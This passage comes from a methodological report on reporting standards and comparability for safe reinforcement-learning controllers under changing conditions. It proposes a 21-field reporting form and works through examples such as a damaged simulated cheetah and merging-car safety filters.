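A shared benchmark would have made Tomashevskiy's three merging studies directly comparable. It could still have defects like those in the charging simulator, and these can bias a comparison even when every method is tested on the same benchmark. The double scaling, for example, affected two controllers but not a third. However, many users are more likely to notice a defect than one team with a private simulator, and a single correction then fixes the benchmark for everyone.

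Requiring code and step-by-step logs would fill gaps in the published measures, but released code often doesn't work. Keita and Homan cite a review of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four security conferences. Of these papers, 40% came with code or other materials, and 44% of those packages ran successfully, so about 18% of the papers had working code. The conferences introduced committees to examine the packages, but this made no statistically significant difference. A strict requirement would increase the share of papers that come with packages, but a smaller share of the packages might run if reluctant authors submitted whatever they had.

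Working code also doesn't prove that it produced the published numbers. Keita and Homan want an independent service to observe each run and sign a record of the code, settings and results with a key that the authors don't hold. The record would include the number of runs, so authors could hide bad runs only by doing them unobserved. Keita and Homan have built such a system, so they aren't neutral about the need for one. Their proposal addresses invented and selected results, which no checklist can detect. But it would have certified the charging simulator's 9,402 rejections as genuine, because the program did produce that number.

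Independent re-runs are the strongest test of whether a result depends on luck. To find defects too, the second team has to write its own program from the published description. A team that did this for the charging study would have built a network with 17 inputs and might have noticed that its results differed. Many original studies already lack the computing power they need, so re-running every result may be impractical. One answer is to re-run only a random sample. If a quarter of a paper's results were wrong, re-running five at random would catch at least one with a probability of about $1 - 0.75^5 = 76\%$. An exact re-run is impossible for tests on real roads or patients, so careful reporting matters most there.

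Domain standards have the best record of producing results that can be pooled, as the insulin trials show. They depend on people in one field agreeing on how to measure harm, and glucose level, following distance and contact force have no common unit. A separate standard for each kind of machine is therefore more realistic than one for all learned controllers. An agreed standard can still be incomplete. The glucose consensus, for example, has no item for how often the algorithm was choosing the dose.

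## A reporting form built from the cases

In nearly every case so far, readers lacked at least one fact they needed, and no published checklist covers all of these facts. The form below gathers them into 21 fields. No journal, regulator or standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether it improves reporting.

Most fields take a number or a short phrase, not a yes or no. Researchers should fill in every field for every study, except the three that begin with "If".

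### What the study tested and how it measured safety

| Group | Field | What to write | Comparison that fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and claim | System | Machine or simulator version, task, seconds per step and usual episode length. | Violations per hour on machines with different step lengths |
| | Claim | The main measure, fixed before the experiment, and the conditions that the claim covers. | A planned result with one that the authors picked afterwards |
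| Shift | What changed | The component (including costs and limits), the physical change and its size in ordinary units. | Two "robust" controllers that faced different faults |
| | When it changed | Between training and use, during operation, or both. Exact times, sudden or gradual, and whether old conditions return. | Fast adaptation with good memory |
| Safety | Violation | The measured quantity, a fixed threshold, how cost grows with severity, and who or what the violation could harm. | Violation counts from any two studies |
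| | Cost limit | If the study uses one: the limit, the period it covers and whether later costs count for less. | Which methods "passed" |
| | Violation counts | Steps and episodes with a violation, and the totals checked. The longest violation in seconds and the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. Training and testing separately. | Many brief violations with a few long ones |
| | After each change | If conditions change during operation: the violation rate in a fixed period after each change, how many runs recovered, and how fast. | Safety in the riskiest period |
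| | Performance | Task reward or success, and the share of episodes that ended early. | A safe controller with one that does nothing |
| Knowledge and updates | Notice | What the experimenters tell the controller about a change, and when. | A controller that detects a change with one that is told |
| | Starting knowledge | Any model, earlier data or simulator information that the controller receives. | Learning from scratch with starting from a good model |
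| | Updates | What may change during operation: network weights, stored experience, memory or nothing. | An adapting controller with a fixed one |

The threshold for a violation has to be fixed because some filters change the threshold as they run. In the CPSS study of merging cars, Tomashevskiy counts a proximity violation when another vehicle comes closer than the active safety margin, and CPSS adapts its margins to the traffic. If the margin grew from 10 to 15 metres in dense traffic, a car 12 metres from its neighbour would start to count as violating, although its driving hadn't changed. A fair count needs the same distance for every car, with or without the filter.

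### The evidence behind the result

| Group | Field | What to write | Comparison that fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines and tuning | Baselines | Results for a frozen controller, retraining from scratch, a classical controller, an almost inactive one and an oracle, plus a run without the change. A reason for each omission. | How much adapting helped in each study |
| | Tuning | Trials per method, the tasks used for tuning and the range searched. On real machines, also the violations during tuning. | Methods that received unequal effort |
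| Fallback | Fallback steps | Steps with the fallback in charge, and total steps. Zero if nothing ever overrides the controller. | Two learned controllers with equal violation rates |
| | Fallback details | If there is a fallback: its trigger, its action, the rule for returning control, the number of activations, violations during fallback, and steps on which no safe action existed. | Two filters with equal fallback rates |
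| Exposure and runs | Exposure | Hours, miles or patients in each condition, separately for each software version. | Clean records of different lengths |
| | Training runs | The result of every run in every condition, and whether any run comes from an earlier paper. | An average over similar runs with one that depends on a single run |
| | Uncertainty | What each "±" means and what varied: training runs, test episodes or conditions. | A real difference with a lucky one |
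| Logs and code | Logs | For each step: the physical quantities behind the constraint, the condition, the proposed and applied actions, and whether the episode ended. For patients and road users, how researchers can get access. | Studies that count in different units |
| | Code | The version that produced the results, and the outcome of any checks on the simulator. | A real difference with a software defect |

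The CPSS study shows why the uncertainty field is necessary. Its collision rate for merging without the filter is 0.1119 ± 0.0616. The ± is the spread across four traffic conditions, so it would stay about as wide if Tomashevskiy trained many more controllers. Without the field, a reader could mistake it for variation between training runs.

Researchers can sometimes recover a missing log entry by rerunning the evaluation. In the cruise-control study, Zhou and colleagues had not recorded why the car fell back on full braking. They reran the evaluation with extra recording, and every action and trajectory was bit-for-bit identical, so the new records explain the original fallbacks. Nobody can repeat a drive on a real road exactly, so experimenters have to decide what to record before it starts.

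### The form for the damaged cheetah

The next table shows the form filled in for the experiment in which Coursey and colleagues repeatedly removed and restored a simulated cheetah's legs. "Derivable" means readers can work out the entry from other published figures or from the standard simulator.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| System | HalfCheetah with a speed limit; the standard simulator has steps of 0.05 seconds and episodes of 1,000 steps | derivable |
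| Claim | High reward, little forgetting and low cost, but no main measure | missing |
| What changed | A whole leg, together with its sensor readings | reported |
| When it changed | During learning; suddenly, every million steps; all three body conditions return | reported |
| Violation | Each step above 3.2096 metres per second costs 1 | reported |
| Cost limit | 25, for the methods that use a limit | reported |
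| Violation counts | A "total cost" in an unclear unit | missing |
| After each change | Cost curves, but no figures | missing |
| Performance | Reward over the last 20 episodes | reported |
| Notice | The controller knows when each change happens | reported |
| Starting knowledge | No model and no earlier training | reported |
| Updates | Network weights; one method also stores 5 million past experiences | reported |
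| Baselines | Eight learning methods; of the five baselines, only the inactive one is derivable (reward 0, cost 0) | missing |
| Tuning | 50 trials on shorter tasks, each scored on 5 episodes; no search ranges | reported |
| Fallback steps | 0 of 8 million | derivable |
| Fallback details | No fallback | not applicable |
| Exposure | 111 simulated hours per run, half of them with an intact body | derivable |
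| Training runs | Five seeds, but only their averages and standard deviations | missing |
| Uncertainty | The ± is the average of three standard deviations, one per body condition | derivable |
| Logs | None mentioned | missing |
| Code | Public, but with no mention of simulator checks | reported |

The study reports ten fields, leaves four others derivable, and omits six. This is better than most of the studies described so far, and the shift specification is complete. The study is also an example of how one physical change can affect two components. Removing a leg changes the robot's movement (transition dynamics) and deletes that leg's sensor readings (observation), so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two a controller struggled with.

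The unclear cost unit is the most serious gap because it prevents comparison with any study that counts violations per hour or per episode. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), an earlier paper on the same robot, defines total cost as a sum over every training step. The newer totals are too low to fit that definition.

The totals are more likely sums of episode averages logged at regular intervals. SafePO, the library that supplied the CPO method for the 2025 paper, tracks cost per episode in this way. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the benchmark page of another safe RL library, gives 20,000 steps as the default length of a training round. With one record per round, a visit has 50 records, so

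$$\text{average cost per episode} = \frac{\text{total cost per visit}}{50}.$$

On this reading, PPO's total of 20,007 for the intact cheetah is an average of 400 violation steps per 1,000-step episode, so the cheetah was speeding 40% of the time. Safe EWC averages 9, and CPO, CPPO-PID and PPO-Lag average 17, 21 and 32. The last three averages are about what one would expect from methods with a limit of 25, which makes this reading likely. The public code could confirm it.

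The missing results for individual runs also prevent readers from comparing how often controllers fail badly. Without its front leg, the cheetah had a total cost of 359 ± 613 under Safe EWC. Four runs near 52 and one near 1,584 would produce these figures, but so would other combinations. In the first case, Safe EWC usually works and occasionally fails badly, which is important to know before putting it on a real robot. Publishing the total cost of each of the five runs would show whether this happened.

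With no violation rates after each change, readers can't compare how safe the methods were just after a leg came off. With no frozen controller to compare against, they can't tell whether continued learning made the robot safer or less safe. They also can't check whether the authors chose their preferred trade-off between reward, forgetting and cost before seeing the results.

### When readers may rank two results

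Some differences between studies concern the test itself, and others only how the researchers counted. Recounting can remove the second kind but not the first. That suggests a rule for two completed forms:

1. Compare the fields System, What changed, When it changed and Notice. If any of them differs, the results can't be ranked. The exception is two studies that cover the same conditions in different proportions and report each condition separately, because readers can then reweight the results, as with robotaxis and human drivers on different mixes of roads.
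2. If those four match, compare the safety fields and the period over which each study counted. If these differ, ranking requires a recount from both studies' logs, or from new runs of their code.
3. If everything matches, rank the results directly, provided that the gap is clearly larger than the variation between training runs.

Researchers can use logs to recount how often a robot exceeded 2.5 metres per second even if its limit was 3.2. But the controller learned to respect only the 3.2 limit, so the recount doesn't show how well it would have kept to 2.5 if trained to do so.

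Extra information doesn't always help a controller. In the growing-pole test, AlphaZero kept the pole up for less time when it was told about the change. A controller that had fewer violations without notice of a change than its rival had with notice therefore doesn't necessarily deserve the higher rank, so the form shouldn't make another exception for it.

The two cheetah papers come closest to allowing a direct ranking. They use the same robot, order of damage, speed limit, advance notice, formula for total cost and number of seeds (five). Both also tested CPO, PPO+EWC and Safe EWC, which should get similar results in each paper if the tests match. With an intact body, CPO's total cost was 787 in the older paper and 832 in the newer one. PPO+EWC's totals were 1,074 and 1,017 without the back leg, and 707 and 656 without the front leg.

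Readers can reasonably compare the two versions of Safe EWC on the intact cheetah. The older version had a total cost of 680 ± 34 and the newer one 433 ± 138, a gap of about 3.5 standard errors. The newer version was safer, probably because of its settings. In 2025, Coursey and colleagues chose the strength of EWC from six values, whereas an automatic search chose the newer settings.

In the same check, CPO's total cost without the front leg was 630 in the older paper but 39 in the newer one. Different settings might explain the difference, or one of the tables may contain an error. Until the cause is known, readers shouldn't rank CPO in that condition.

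CPO's average costs and rewards on the ant, and their standard deviations, are the same in both papers after rounding in all three body conditions, so the newer paper probably reuses the older runs. If so, its list of specially tuned CPO settings doesn't describe those runs, because the older paper used SafePO's ready-made settings. Anyone who pooled the two papers would also count the same five runs twice, so the form includes a question about whether any runs come from an earlier paper.

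CPSS and LILAC+ can be ranked only after their results are converted to a common measure. Both restrain a car in the same merging task, and both studies include traffic that doesn't change. Tomashevskiy reported collision rates for CPSS and steps with a violation for LILAC+. Collisions would be the fairest common measure, because the filters use different margins but are both meant to prevent crashes. Tomashevskiy provides scripts and configurations for CPSS, so other researchers could rerun it and count collisions per episode. They would need logs or new runs to count collisions for LILAC+, and several training seeds for both. The conversion wouldn't work for changing traffic, because the two studies changed it in different ways.

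CPSS and the cruise-control filter are both safety layers around a learned driver, but we can't rank them from their test results. In the CPSS test, a car merges among several vehicles as the traffic changes, whereas in the cruise-control test, a car follows one other car as its own mass or braking strength changes. Recounting the results wouldn't make them comparable, so finding out which filter is better would require running both in the same simulator.

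### One summary score or several measures

Anyone who buys or approves a controller eventually has to make one decision from all its measurements. A published formula for combining them at least shows how they are weighted, and it stops authors from promoting whichever measure makes their method look best. Wibowo and colleagues combine some measures in their shift adaptation score but report the immediate impact of a change separately.

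Run and Ding argue for reading several measures together, because different combinations point to different faults. A controller that earns a high return but is easily misled by old memories is powerful but brittle. One that ignores misleading memories but does badly when old conditions come back has probably forgotten too much. The two could easily get the same overall score, even though they need opposite repairs.

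For safety, the larger problem is the choice of weights. The 2025 paper set Safe EWC's penalty weight to five by dividing PPO+EWC's highest reward by its highest cost, to make the two equally important. But that only makes them equally large, because how bad speeding is depends on what the robot might hit.

The choice of weight can decide the winner. Suppose a score subtracts $w$ times the average cost per episode from the final reward. With the converted costs for the intact cheetah, PPO beats Safe EWC if

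$$3{,}892 - 400\,w > 2{,}450 - 9\,w,$$

which is true for any $w$ below about 3.7. Above that, Safe EWC wins. Separate measures are therefore the better default. A study can add a summary score if it also publishes the weights and explains why a violation should cost that much.

### Common thresholds or local ones

Common thresholds let researchers pool results from different studies. Researchers could combine 37 insulin trials in a meta-analysis because they all used the same glucose range. If each team had chosen its own range, combining the trials would have required the raw sensor readings from every one.

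But a common number can lose its meaning on another machine, as the cheetah's cost limit of 25 did on the robot arm. Coursey and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a domain expert or operator would have to set the tolerance. Even for one machine, the right limit depends on its surroundings, since a warehouse robot can safely move faster behind a fence than among people.

The glucose consensus uses shared thresholds but sets different targets for older or high-risk patients, which is a good compromise. Robotics researchers could similarly report the share of time above 3, 4 and 5 metres per second alongside the local limit. Readers with stricter requirements could then use the same study.

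### A short core or one long form

The case for one long form is that specialists can overlook things, as the glucose consensus did with time in automated mode. If each field wrote its own list, some lists would probably leave out the fallback again. A single form would also stop authors from deciding for themselves that an awkward question doesn't apply.

On the other hand, most questions on a form that fully covered insulin pumps, cars and robot arms would be irrelevant to any one study. Authors already leave explanations on checklists empty or very short, and more questions would probably make this worse. People in a field also know best which harms matter there.

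A core with compulsory additions seems the better choice. All 21 fields would belong to the core, and certain answers would trigger further questions:

- For insulin dosing, time below 70 and 54 mg/dL, the sensor model and how users announce meals.
- For road vehicles, mileage by type of road and the cause of each takeover.
- For robots that touch things, the largest contact force.
- For controllers that adapt through memory, Run and Ding's items on what the model stores, retrieves and forgets.

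The number of fallback steps has to stay in the core, because readers need it in every field.

A journal that found even 21 fields too many could require only complete logs, code and the few facts that nobody can reconstruct later. The logs would cover violation counts, recovery, fallback steps and exposure. Authors would need to report separately which measure they chose in advance, how much tuning they did first and whether they discarded any runs, because logs of the final runs don't show this.

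The drawback is that this leaves readers with a lot of work. The cheetah experiment has eight methods, five seeds and 8 million steps per run, or 320 million steps in all. With ten numbers per step at four bytes each, the log would be about 13 gigabytes. That is easy to store, but few people choosing a controller will analyse it, so authors should still publish the summary figures.
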